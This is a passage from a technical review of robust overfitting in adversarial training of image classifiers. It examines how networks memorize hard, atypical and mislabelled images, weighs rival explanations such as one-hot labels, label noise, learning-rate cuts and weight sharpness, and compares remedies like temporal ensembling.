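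But the model builds in much of what it's meant to explain. It assumes that the memorization feature is robust in training and non-robust on new images, which is almost the same as assuming that the robust fit does not carry over. Li and Li's patch model needs no such assumption, because its memorizing weights result from training. The memorization feature is also a single number shared by all hard images, which is an odd way to represent something specific to each one.

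Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard images to the training set lowers robust accuracy on every kind of new image. The proof requires the classifier to add a nonzero constant, called a bias, to its score. But the two classes mirror each other, so the classifier has no need for a bias, and without one, accuracy on ordinary images doesn't depend on the number of hard images. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that fitting hard images reduces robustness on others.

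Their case for a third kind of feature rests on the leave-out experiment. They argue that if hard images had robust features, a network trained on the other images would recognize them under attack, and that if hard images had only non-robust features, no network could fit them under attack. The second step is sound, but the first is doubtful because a hard image could contain a robust feature that is too weak or too rare for the network to learn from the remaining images.

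### Hard, atypical and mislabelled images

"Hard", "atypical" and "mislabelled" describe different properties of an image, though people often treat such images as one group. An image is hard if its loss stays high through much of training, which depends on the training method and the budget as well as the image. It is atypical if it looks unlike most of its class. It is mislabelled if its label is wrong, regardless of how any network handles it.

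A small, dim photograph of an ordinary cat can be hard without being atypical, since it may show a cat's usual features only weakly, as images with a low $r$ do in Liu and colleagues' linear model. An ordinary picture of a car can be mislabelled "truck". A hairless cat is atypical but correctly labelled, and a network might learn from it to recognize other hairless cats.

Feldman's score can't separate atypical images from mislabelled ones, because networks that haven't trained on them tend to get both wrong. Li and colleagues add another type of rarity, class imbalance, where a whole class has few images. They also report that counting how often a network gets an image right during training gives a rank correlation of 0.85 with a score that requires retraining many networks. The count is therefore a fair substitute for such scores in ordinary training, though the correlation may be weaker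 in adversarial training.

Fitting a correctly labelled atypical image may help the model classify similar new images, at least when they are not attacked. Fitting a wrong label doesn't help on new images unless they contain the same labelling error.

### Helpful and harmful atypical images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, studied atypical images in CIFAR-100. They counted a training image as atypical if its Feldman score in ordinary training was above 0.15, and about 40% were. They then collected the test images that an ordinary network classifies correctly noticeably more often if it has trained on one particular atypical image.

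After 200 epochs of PGD-AT, a ResNet-18 had about 80% robust accuracy on the atypical training images, and a WRN-28-10 had nearly 100%. Clean accuracy on the related test images rose gradually to almost 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at around 10% throughout training, no matter how well the network fitted the atypical training images.

With a hundred classes, 10% is well above chance, but only about a quarter of the correct answers stayed correct under attack. Xu and colleagues point out that robustness generally takes much more data to learn than clean accuracy, and the training set may contain only one or two examples of a rare kind of image. On this view, a single example can be enough for a network to recognize a similar image, but not to learn which of its features an attacker can't change.

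Training on atypical images also affected performance on typical ones. Xu and colleagues kept all training images with a Feldman score below 0.02 and added none, a fifth or all of the atypical images. They tested the networks on typical test images, leaving out those that ordinary networks often got wrong. The results for ResNet-18 at the end of training were as follows.

| Atypical training images | Clean accuracy, typical test images | Robust accuracy, typical test images |
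|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% |
| All | 85% | 44% |

The network did better with far fewer training images. Atypical images did not cause this harm in ordinary training. The comparison uses the end of training, after robust overfitting has set in, so the difference might be smaller between the best checkpoints. The results also don't show that atypical images are bad on balance, since these networks would also face atypical images in use.

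Xu and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks very much like an apple. An ordinary network can fit the plate using an incidental detail and still recognize apples by their roundness and colour. An attack can erase that detail, so an adversarially trained network may have to associate roundness and colour with plates, which makes apples harder to recognize. Other atypical images, such as an unusual bird that looks like nothing else in the dataset, would then be harmless and could improve clean accuracy.

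In this explanation, the harm comes from features that the network also uses outside the box around the image of the plate. The box doesn't need to contain any images of apples, and it very likely doesn't, because images are so far apart.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Xu and colleagues compared how a ResNet-18 represents typical images of different classes in its last layer before the output. With more atypical images in the training set, the "cosine distance" between classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59, which they take to mean that the classes became harder to tell apart. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean the classes became easier to tell apart. Even if the label is right, the change is modest, and the comparison doesn't show which atypical images caused it.

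### Noisy labels that robust training leaves unfitted

*How benign is benign overfitting?* reports that adversarially trained networks fail to fit some noisy labels and some rare but correctly labeled examples. This is surprising if such networks can memorize nearly everything.

The clearest experiment used MNIST with random labels on 15% of the images. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set. A network trained with PGD-AT at ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. If random labels had made no difference, about 150 of the errors would have been on such images, so the network was slower to fit them or less able to.

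The network still fitted most of the wrong labels, about 7,100 of roughly 8,100. Fifteen per cent of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000, had received random labels, and about 900 of those would have been correct by chance. A large perturbation budget can also make some wrong labels impossible to fit under attack. At ε = 0.3, a network can fit two differently labelled images under attack only if they are more than 0.6 apart. When Yang and colleagues gave every MNIST image a random label, the closest pair with different labels was only 0.231 apart.

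The paper also looks at mislabelled images already in MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the examples it shows, ordinary networks fitted the wrong labels and robust networks did not. But the researchers found these examples among the robust networks' training errors, so this search would have missed any mislabelled images that those networks had fitted. The examples show that robust networks leave some wrong labels unfitted, but not how many.

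The comparison is more systematic for rare images. The CIFAR-10 training images that only the ordinary network fitted had higher Feldman scores than their class as a whole. *How benign is benign overfitting?* pairs some of these images with very similar test images that the robust network also got wrong. Failing to fit rare training images can therefore lower clean test accuracy, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that fitting them raises it.

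The findings fit together once we consider how far each network had got with its training set. Three factors seem to matter:

- **Network size.** On the atypical CIFAR-100 images, Xu and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy, about 20 points more than their ResNet-18.
- **Length of training.** A network leaves many hard images unfitted if it stops before their loss falls. The images that Lee and Chung's networks misclassified at their best checkpoints are an example, since a network trained to the end fitted even shuffled labels on them.
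- **Budget.** A larger budget makes hard images harder still, so a given network needs more time or more capacity to fit them.

Robust training therefore seems to postpone the fitting of noisy and rare images. Whether it ever fits them depends on the set-up.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* also gives a theoretical reason why fitting wrong labels could make a network vulnerable. Suppose that most images fall into a limited number of small clusters, each with a radius ρ and a single true class. With enough training images, every cluster is likely to contain at least one with a wrong label. Any new image in the cluster is within 2ρ of that mislabelled image, so an attacker who can change images by up to 2ρ can turn the new image into the mislabelled one. A network that has fitted the wrong label will then misclassify it. For 100 equally likely clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000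 training images are enough for every cluster to contain a mislabelled image with 95% probability.

The argument applies to any classifier that fits its training set, but only if the attacker can reach the mislabelled image. On CIFAR-10, the attacker cannot do this at the usual budget. The distances measured by Yang and colleagues are too large, even if adversarial training extends the wrong label to the whole box around the image.

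Wrong labels could still harm predictions on distant images by changing which images the network treats as similar. In the paper's experiment with noisy copies of just two MNIST digits, successful attacks moved an image close to mislabelled training images of the other class in the network's last layer. With enough pixel noise, the network could fit the wrong labels with hardly any test error, but its error under attack rose sharply. These networks had undergone ordinary training, so the result shows that fitting wrong labels can cause this harm, but not how much of it occurs in adversarial training.

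### What membership inference adds

Another way to look for memorization is a membership inference attack, which Li and colleagues describe as an attempt to determine whether a given example was in the training set. Their survey notes that adversarially trained networks leak more information about membership. At first sight, this is independent evidence of memorization, because it doesn't depend on a difficulty score or on changing the training set.

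The simplest membership inference attack adversarially perturbs an image and guesses that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. Li and Li's widest network correctly classified nearly all perturbed training images but only half of the perturbed test images. Given equal numbers of both, the attack would be right about 75% of the time. Without the perturbation, it would be right only about 57% of the time, because the network also classified most clean test images correctly. The greater leak with perturbation follows directly from the gap between robust training and test accuracy, so a success rate of about 75% provides no new information about individual images.

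Measuring the attack's success separately for easy and hard images would tell us more. If Lee and colleagues' leave-out results also hold for images left out one at a time, the attack should identify nearly every hard image correctly and do little better than guessing on the easy ones. If it worked equally well on easy images, that would count against the idea that networks memorize mainly the hard ones.

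## Competing explanations of the fall in robust test accuracy

Robust test accuracy starts to fall at about the time a network begins to fit adversarial versions of the harder training images, but the timing alone doesn't show why. Researchers have offered at least six explanations, which variously concern the labels, the images, the learning rate or the weights.

### One-hot labels on perturbed images

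In 2021, Dong and colleagues proposed that one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others, are wrong for some perturbed images. Some training images lie close to a class boundary before an attack, and the worst perturbation can bring them closer. They argue that full confidence is a poor target once the attack has changed the image, but they don't claim that the dataset's labels are mistaken.

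Suppose an attacked picture of a cat looks so much like a dog that the right probabilities are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". A network that outputs these probabilities has a loss of 0.51 against the one-hot label "cat", and training can reduce the loss to 0.01 by raising the probability of "cat" to 0.99. But if four in ten new images of this kind are really dogs, that change raises the average loss on the new images from 0.67 to 1.85.

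Two observations support the hypothesis. Robust overfitting didn't occur at small perturbation budgets, where an attack leaves the class of most images clear. The hard images are also much the same for different networks. Dong and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture from different random starts and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The Kendall coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.85, so about 92.5% of all pairs of images were in the same order in both rankings. The result was similar for two different architectures.

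However, both observations fit every other explanation too. A small budget also gives the attacker fewer features to exploit and leaves the network with fewer hard images. The agreement between rankings shows that some images are hard, but not that their labels are unsuitable.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain how excess confidence would lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first, so raising the probability of "cat" from 0.6 to 0.99 doesn't affect it. Excess confidence can lower robust accuracy only through the changes in the network that produce it.

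Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that the change might be a shift from features shared by several classes to features that belong to one class only. Cars and trucks, for example, share wheels. Wheels help to distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", and a car's one-hot label penalizes any probability on "truck". Wei and colleagues argue that the network uses shared features while the loss is high and drops them later.

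To measure this, they multiplied each feature in the network's last layer by its weight for a class to get the feature's contribution to that class's score. They averaged the contributions over attacked test images and added up the similarities between classes. In a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, the total rose until the best checkpoint at epoch 108, then fell markedly by the end of training. When the training targets included another network's probabilities, the total hardly changed between the best checkpoint and the last.

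These measurements show that shared features and robustness decline together, but not that one-hot labels cause the decline. Consider a simple example with three classes (car, truck and frog), in which wheels add 2 to the scores for "car" and "truck". At the start of training, this reduces the loss on a car from 1.10 to 0.76. Late in training, once other features have given "car" a lead of 5, it still reduces the loss, but only from 0.013 to 0.008. Training on the label alone therefore does little to preserve the feature, but it doesn't push the network to discard it.

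The network may drop features that classes share because attacks can exploit them. Adding a trace of wheels to an image of a frog, for example, raises the scores of two wrong classes at once. Wei and colleagues prove for artificial data that larger attack budgets make the network more likely to drop shared features. They also accept that the network memorizes individual training images late in training, so their explanation adds to the memorization account.

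### Label noise from the perturbation

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021, a different group from Dong and colleagues) traces the problem to the perturbation itself. Adversarial training gives the perturbed image the clean image's label. If the perturbation shifts the class probabilities, that label no longer matches them.

Suppose a set of identical images certainly shows a frog, and the attack lowers the true probability of "frog" to 0.9. Drawing new labels from the new probabilities would give a tenth of the images another class, so Dong, Liu and Shang count a tenth of the labels copied from the original images as noise. Since the attack changes every image, even a slight shift in the probabilities can create a lot of noise.

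They prove a lower bound for a one-step attack on an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities. With probability $1-\kappa$, the share of noisy labels is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\kappa}}.$$

Here $q$ is the average probability of the assigned label on clean images, and $N$ is the number of images. Dong, Liu and Shang call $q$ data quality. $L$ limits how steeply the true probability can change with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are that probability's smallest and largest curvature within the budget. At small budgets the first term dominates, so the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the images.

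The bound gives little information about CIFAR-10. For 50,000 images and κ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.006, so the bound rules nothing out unless the first term is larger than that. If every clean image has only one plausible label, $q$ is 1, the first term is zero and the bound is negative. Even for ambiguous images, $\sigma_m$ is probably close to zero because it is the smallest curvature in any of 3,072 directions.

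The word "noise" may also be misleading, because "frog" is still the most probable class for every perturbed image in the example, so each copied label remains the best single answer. Random labels on a tenth of the images would be a different problem, because they would teach the network wrong answers.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Dong, Liu and Shang used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on this fixed set. The new network clearly overfitted with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but not on unperturbed images. Gaussian noise didn't cause overfitting either, even at 80/255. The content of the perturbations therefore matters more than their size, and overfitting can occur even when the perturbations aren't updated during training.

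These results don't establish that the labels cause the fall in robust test accuracy, though. Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial perturbations carry information about other classes. A network that learns to classify a frog with added bird-like features as "frog" may learn a false meaning for those features, whatever the right probabilities for the image are.

Dong, Liu and Shang also trained networks for far longer than usual at a fixed learning rate. In a WRN-28-5, robust test error rose and then, after about 1,000 epochs, fell again. In a medium-sized network it rose without falling again, and in a small one it kept falling. Ordinary training can produce the same sequence, known as double descent, when many labels are wrong. The later recovery is hard to reconcile with any theory in which fitting the training images closely is harmful in itself, since the network keeps training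 on the same images while it recovers.

### Small losses or hard images

Dong and colleagues attribute the fall in robust test accuracy to hard images, as do Liu and colleagues. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) explicitly dispute Dong and colleagues' explanation. They conclude what looks like the opposite, that images with a small loss cause the fall.

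Yu and colleagues first compared perturbation budgets. Under a weak attack, nearly all training images had a small loss and robust test accuracy didn't decline. Under a strong attack, accuracy declined, and many training images had large losses while many others had small ones. Either group could have caused the decline, so they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, without one group or the other.

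| Images left out | When | Did robust test accuracy still decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a large loss | From about epoch 100 | Yes, substantially |
| Those with a small loss | From the beginning | No |

A further experiment divided the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate fell at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small afterwards. The decline was due mainly to the second group.

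The contradiction largely disappears because the two groups measured loss differently. Liu and colleagues ranked images by their average loss over all epochs, while Yu and colleagues used the loss at the current step. An image whose loss is 2.5 for the first 110 epochs and 0.3 for the remaining 90 has an average loss of 1.51, so it ranks as hard, but from epoch 111 it counts as a small-loss image. An image with a loss of 0.3 throughout also counts as a small-loss image, but it belongs to the easy group, and networks that Liu and colleagues trained on only the easiest images showed no decline in robust test accuracy.

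The ablation also tests how closely the network fits certain images more than it tests the images themselves. In the procedure that Yu and colleagues describe, an image stops contributing to the weight updates when its current loss is below the threshold, so training no longer pushes the network to fit it more closely. Preventing this late fitting also prevented the decline in robust test accuracy, which is fairly direct evidence that late fitting causes it.

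If the hardest images were necessary for robust overfitting, leaving out the large-loss images from epoch 100 should have prevented much of it. Images of medium difficulty may be enough to cause it. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that in a ResNet-18, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40% (over 20,000 images) after the first cut in the learning rate. A loss below 0.5 means that the correct class has a probability above 0.61. The share was only 20% under a method by Yu and colleagues that raises small losses by perturbing the weights. Some of the low-loss images were easy from the start, but late fitting seems to involve far more than the hardest tenth of the training set.

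An experiment could settle the matter by ranking the images by average loss in one training run, then removing a single difficulty group from a second run at epoch 100 and keeping it out. The two rows of the table are also harder to compare because Yu and colleagues began the two removals at different times, since removing large-loss images earlier would have made training unstable.

### Sudden confidence in particular images

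*On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) extended the small-loss account beyond robust overfitting. The paper uses "over-memorization" for a sudden rise in the network's confidence on certain training images that persists even after those images are removed from training. Over-memorization appears in ordinary training, in robust overfitting and in the catastrophic overfitting that can follow training against a one-step attack. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), again presents it as common to all three.

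Lin and colleagues' most detailed evidence comes from ordinary training. Shortly after the first learning-rate cut, the share of images with a loss below 0.2 (a probability above 0.82) jumped by 20%. They then removed various groups of these images and measured the gap between training and test performance.

| Confidently classified images removed | Gap between training and test performance |
|---|---|
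| None | 4.84% |
| All | 4.63% |
| Only those with a small loss before the cut | 5.57% |
| Only those whose loss became small after it | 4.42% |

The pattern agrees with Yu and colleagues' result, but the improvements are at most 0.42 points and could partly reflect chance variation between runs. Lin and colleagues did not report the same division for adversarial training. In that setting, they only removed the confidently classified images as one group, which reduced robust overfitting.

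When training left out the images that had recently become easy, their average loss rose by only about 0.01. Lin and colleagues interpret this as an unusually lasting memory. But a network would also keep a low loss on an image it didn't remember if it could recognize that image from others. Feldman's score would separate the two cases, but removing an image partway through training doesn't, because the network has already learned from it.

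The network also tends to be confident on the same training images whether or not they are attacked. Lin and colleagues divided the training set into tenths by loss, once with an attack and once without. The most confident (lowest-loss) tenth in each case shared about 90% of its images with the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They found the same for TRADES. Late fitting therefore affects how the network treats the image itself, not just one perturbation of it. The result identifies the images involved but doesn't explain why confidence in them would make other images vulnerable.

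### The cut in the learning rate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, explain both when robust test accuracy falls and why. In their CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy stayed level to the end of training if the learning rate remained constant. It began to fall as soon as they cut the learning rate, no matter when they did so. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, made the decline worse.

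In one explanation, adversarial training is a game between an attacker, which perturbs the images, and a trainer, which updates the weights. At a high learning rate, the updates are too coarse to fit the fine patterns that the attacker manipulates, so the attacker and trainer remain in balance. A lower rate lets the network fit more intricate decision boundaries around individual training images, until attacks on those images stop working.

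Wang and colleagues checked this by saving perturbed training images that a network had misclassified at epoch 60. From epoch 150 on, a network with a constant learning rate classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. After a cut in the learning rate, the network got most of them right.

The harm to new images, on this account, comes from non-robust features with a false meaning:

1. The attack adds faint dog-like features to a training image of a cat, and the network calls it a dog.
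2. After the learning-rate cut, the network fits the perturbed image as a cat. It now associates those dog-like features with "cat".
3. A new photograph of a dog already contains similar features. The attacker can strengthen them to make the network answer "cat", which is easier than adding the features of a cat.

This mechanism implies that training errors in one direction should lead to test errors in the other. If attacks made the network mistake many training cats for dogs before the learning rate was cut, it should mistake more test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, which increased steadily after the cut and was almost absent at a constant learning rate. Attacked test images also contained fewer and fewer features of the class the network mistook them for.

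The mirrored errors are the most specific evidence for any of the accounts, but they could have another explanation. Cats and dogs resemble each other, so a network that becomes less robust for any reason will probably mistake each for the other more often. The constant-rate run doesn't rule this out, because its robust test accuracy didn't fall. A better comparison would be a network that lost robustness without fitting its training images more closely.

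The learning-rate cut can't be essential, because Dong, Liu and Shang observed robust overfitting at a fixed rate. They used different networks and trained for much longer, so both results could be correct if a lower rate merely speeds up fitting that would eventually happen anyway. Their experiment with fixed perturbations also shows that overfitting can occur without a contest between trainer and attacker. It doesn't rule out the false-meaning mechanism, because a network can assign a false meaning to a fixed perturbation as well as to a new one.

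Wang and colleagues object that theories based on random labels or double descent don't explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. This is a weak objection to Dong, Liu and Shang, who hold that the attack creates the label noise, so ordinary training has none.

The size of the perturbation budget provides a better test. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 20/255 and found that robust overfitting increased up to about 10/255 and then decreased. Raising the budget above 8/255 only after the learning-rate cut also made robust test accuracy fall less. If the fall followed the amount of label noise, larger perturbations should have made it worse. Both results make sense if label noise does harm only once the network fits it, since a strong enough attack prevents the fitting. Every explanation based on late fitting implies the same results, so they don't specifically favour the game explanation.

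### Sharpness in the weights

The last explanation is that the loss landscape becomes sharp, so a small shift in the weights raises the training loss a lot. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) measured this by moving a network's weights in a random direction and generating new adversarial perturbations at every step. Earlier studies reused perturbations made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss, and found no clear connection between sharpness and robustness.

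For a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the loss landscape stayed flat until the best checkpoint at epoch 103. It then became sharper as the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened, until robust accuracy was 84% on the training set and 43% on the test set. The pattern held for two other architectures, two other datasets, an $\ell_2$ attack and two other learning-rate schedules. Methods with smaller gaps, including TRADES, had flatter landscapes.

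Part of this connection follows from how well the network fits its training images. When the weights move, the loss can rise more in a network with a low training loss than in one that still misclassifies many images. The 2020 paper notes that stopping early gave the flattest landscape but not the highest robust test accuracy, because robust training accuracy was then only about 60%. Flatness thus goes with a small gap between training and test accuracy, but a network can also have a small gap because it fits its training images poorly.

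Sharpness seems to reflect more than how closely a network fits its training data. Dong and colleagues used four measures to compare networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels. Flatness was the most reliable of the four, even though some of the networks fitted their training images about equally well.

The experiments that flatten the loss landscape don't show that sharpness causes the decline. Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced in the 2020 paper, trains the network under the most harmful small shift of its weights, and the decline nearly disappears. But Yu and colleagues used weight perturbation because it stops the network from fitting small-loss images, so the method changes both the fit and the flatness. Softer labels also change both. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) found a flatter landscape after training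 with softened labels, without perturbing the weights.

### Which accounts are rivals

Most of these accounts are compatible. One-hot labels could explain why the loss on hard images keeps changing the weights, and a lower learning rate could explain when the network starts to fit those images. The images that Yu and colleagues blame would then be the ones the network has just fitted, and the sudden confidence that Lin and colleagues describe would be the same fitting seen in the network's predictions. False meanings for non-robust features could explain why this fitting lowers robust test accuracy, and sharpness could be a sign of that harm in the weights.

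The accounts become rivals when they make one of these elements the cause. They then have different consequences.

| Proposed cause | What should follow if it is the main cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | Less confident targets for hard images prevent the decline, with the same attack and learning rate | Supportive, but the targets differed in other ways too |
| Label noise from perturbations | Ordinary training on fixed perturbed images overfits, and very long training brings a recovery | Both observed; false feature meanings could also explain the first |
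| Fitting to a very small loss | Halting the fit at a threshold prevents the decline | Observed, though this also changes flatness |
| Over-memorization | Removing recently fitted images helps in ordinary training too | Observed, with a small effect |
| Lower learning rate | No decline at a constant rate | Observed in shorter runs, contradicted in much longer ones |
| Sharp weights | Of two networks with an equal fit to the same labels, the flatter is more robust | No clean test |

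Another difference is that Wei and colleagues say the network loses useful features, while Wang and colleagues say it gains misleading ones. Both could happen in the same network, but restoring the useful features would not remove the misleading ones. Nobody appears to have measured both effects in one experiment.

### A newer test with different teachers

The most informative recent test addresses both labels and images. It uses adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher network's probabilities on perturbed images. Lee and Chung used this method to examine the training images that robust networks consistently misclassify at their best checkpoints. They call these images the robustly unlearnable set.

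The student's robust overfitting decreased when the teacher was the best checkpoint of a network with the same architecture, but got worse when the teacher was the final checkpoint. Soft labels alone are therefore not enough to reduce robust overfitting. Teachers that were less certain about the unlearnable images tended to produce more robust students, which supports the core of the one-hot hypothesis, that excess confidence on hard images is harmful.

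Lee and Chung explain the result with a two-layer network trained on artificial data. Most training images contain a feature that the student can use, but a few contain only a feature that it can't detect. If the student gives one of these few images a probability of 0.5 and the teacher's target is also 0.5, the difference is zero and the image doesn't change the weights. If the target is close to 1, the difference of about 0.5 keeps changing the weights until the student memorizes the image's noise. Lee and Chung prove that this noise eventually outweighs the useful feature. Their proof allows no more of these images than the logarithm of the number of values in a patch. Even for a patch of 3,072 values, that is about 8, whereas the unlearnable sets of the real networks each contain more than a thousand images.

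The teachers in the real experiments also differed in more than their confidence on these images. A final checkpoint assigns different probabilities across the whole training set, so its effect on the student could come from its targets on other images. Changing one teacher's targets on only the unlearnable images would be a cleaner test.

Network size poses a further difficulty. Lee and Chung found 8,979 unlearnable images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. If these images drive robust overfitting, the largest network should overfit least. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust test accuracy under PGD-AT fell by 6.3 points in a PreActResNet-18 and by 8.1 points in a WRN-34-10. Larger networks may fit each remaining hard image more completely, or they may already have memorized some hard images by the best checkpoint, in which case the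 count of misclassified images understates how many are hard.

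## What happens when the late fitting is prevented

If robust test accuracy falls because the network fits the harder training images late in training, then preventing that late fitting should stop the fall. Early stopping, the remedy that Rice and colleagues proposed, can't test this, because keeping the best checkpoint avoids the decline whatever its cause. But it does set a standard for other remedies, since a method that lets training run to the end is only worth using if the final network has higher robust test accuracy than the best checkpoint of PGD-AT.

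### Temporal ensembling

Dong and colleagues based their remedy on the hypothesis that one-hot labels demand too much confidence on hard images under attack. They adapted temporal ensembling, a technique for learning from few or unreliable labels. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalizes new predictions that depart from it. Each epoch involves three steps:

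1. The program updates the average $p_i$ with the network's prediction for the clean image $x_i$, using the rule $p_i\leftarrow\eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)f_\theta(x_i)$. With η = 0.9, the newest prediction makes up a tenth of the average.
2. It rescales the average so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives $\hat p_i$.
3. It trains the network on perturbed images with an extra term, the squared distance between the prediction under attack and $\hat p_i$.

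The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big\{\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

The weight $w$ rises gradually to 30, so the one-hot labels dominate at first. By the time the learning rate falls, the average for an easy image agrees with its label, so the extra term has little effect. The average for a hard image is still uncertain, so the extra term counteracts the push towards full confidence.

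Suppose there are only two classes and the average prediction for a hard picture of a cat is 0.5 for each. The cross-entropy alone is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 1. With $w=30$, the two terms together are lowest at about 0.52. The average then rises slowly, because each new prediction is slightly more confident than the last. If the clean and attacked predictions were the same, the probability would reach only about 0.65 after another 100 epochs. Temporal ensembling therefore greatly slows the late fitting but does not prevent it entirely.

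When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, its robust test accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at the best checkpoint to 41.84% at the final one. With temporal ensembling, it fell from 50.59% to 49.62%, so the final network was still 1.9 points above the best PGD-AT checkpoint. Over three runs, the average decline was 6.2 points without temporal ensembling and 1.0 with it. On SVHN, the decline shrank from 8.4 points to 0.8. The decline was harder to remove in a larger network, WRN-34-10, which lost 2.7 points under ten-step PGD with temporal ensembling and 6.3 without it.

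TRADES had less room to improve. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.6 points instead of 2.1, and its best checkpoint improved only from 48.86% to 49.40%.

These results agree with the one-hot hypothesis, but the experiment changes more than the labels of hard images. Every training image gets the extra term, and the attack maximizes that term along with the cross-entropy, so the network also trains on different perturbations. The size of the remaining decline is uncertain because Dong and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set under ten-step PGD. Accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints, so the highest value will usually exceed the last one a little, even without a real decline.

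### Other remedies

Dong and colleagues compared temporal ensembling with four other methods, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Method | What it changes | Clean test accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust test accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust test accuracy, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | – | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | Moves the same share of probability from the label to the other classes for every image | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
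| Self-adaptive training | Uses averaged past predictions in the training targets | 82.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | Adds the predictions of two teacher networks and averages the weights over training | 84.84% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Co-teaching | Trains two networks, each on images that the other has selected | 81.94% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Temporal ensembling | Penalizes departures from averaged past predictions | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

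Temporal ensembling has the highest accuracy at the best checkpoint, but it leads distillation with weight averaging by only 0.17 points. That is within the variation between runs, since temporal ensembling's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 points over three runs. At the final checkpoint, self-adaptive training and distillation were slightly ahead. The table doesn't show which of these three methods is best.

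Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount and only reduces the decline from 5.9 points to 4.6, so softer labels aren't sufficient to prevent it. They don't seem necessary either. Co-teaching filters out images that look mislabelled, normally those with a large loss, and keeps the one-hot labels on the rest, yet the decline shrinks to 1.1 points. How well a method prevents the decline seems to depend on whether it keeps the network from fitting particular images.

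The co-teaching result is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which leaving out large-loss images from about epoch 100 didn't prevent the decline. The outcome probably depends on when the removal starts and on the loss threshold. A high threshold keeps many images of medium difficulty, which the network can then fit.

Distillation with weight averaging is the only remedy in the table that also improved clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, perhaps because one of its two teachers is an ordinary network. The method combines two remedies, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of weight averaging from that of the teachers.

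In their study of hard images, Liu and colleagues examined why such remedies work. They found that self-adaptive training gives hard images targets that the network can match much more easily than the true labels, while for easy images the two are about equally easy to match. Instancewise adversarial training, which adjusts the perturbation budget for each image, gave hard images smaller budgets. Both methods keep the network from having to fit the hardest combinations of image and label, the first by changing the label and the second by weakening the attack.

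One method did the opposite and gave more weight to images that PGD can break in few steps. Its reported robustness was good, but later attacks designed specifically for it showed that it was vulnerable. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for their explanation, though a method can be vulnerable for many reasons.

They also tried two remedies of their own in a faster form of adversarial training, which starts each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation and takes a single gradient step. Without either remedy, a 34-layer Wide ResNet reached 44.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Weighting each image by the probability the network gave to its correct class raised this to 46.15%. Replacing part of each one-hot label with averaged past predictions under attack raised it to 51.17%.

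The weighting did not work when Lee and colleagues ran the same code with ordinary PGD-AT. The averaged targets helped by about a point, but the weighting reduced clean accuracy to 25.91% and robust accuracy to 21.93%. This weighting nearly ignores images that the network gets wrong, so the network may never learn enough from them to get them right. Lee and colleagues' own weighting used difficulty scores from earlier in training and reached 53.20%. It seems important for the network to learn what it can from the harder images before their influence is reduced.

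### Leaving out the hardest images

Removing the hardest images is a more direct test, because the network can't fit an image that is no longer in the training set. Lee and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and usually began removing images at epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate. They also tested two kinds of label smoothing. The table gives robust test accuracy under PGD and the stronger attack A³.

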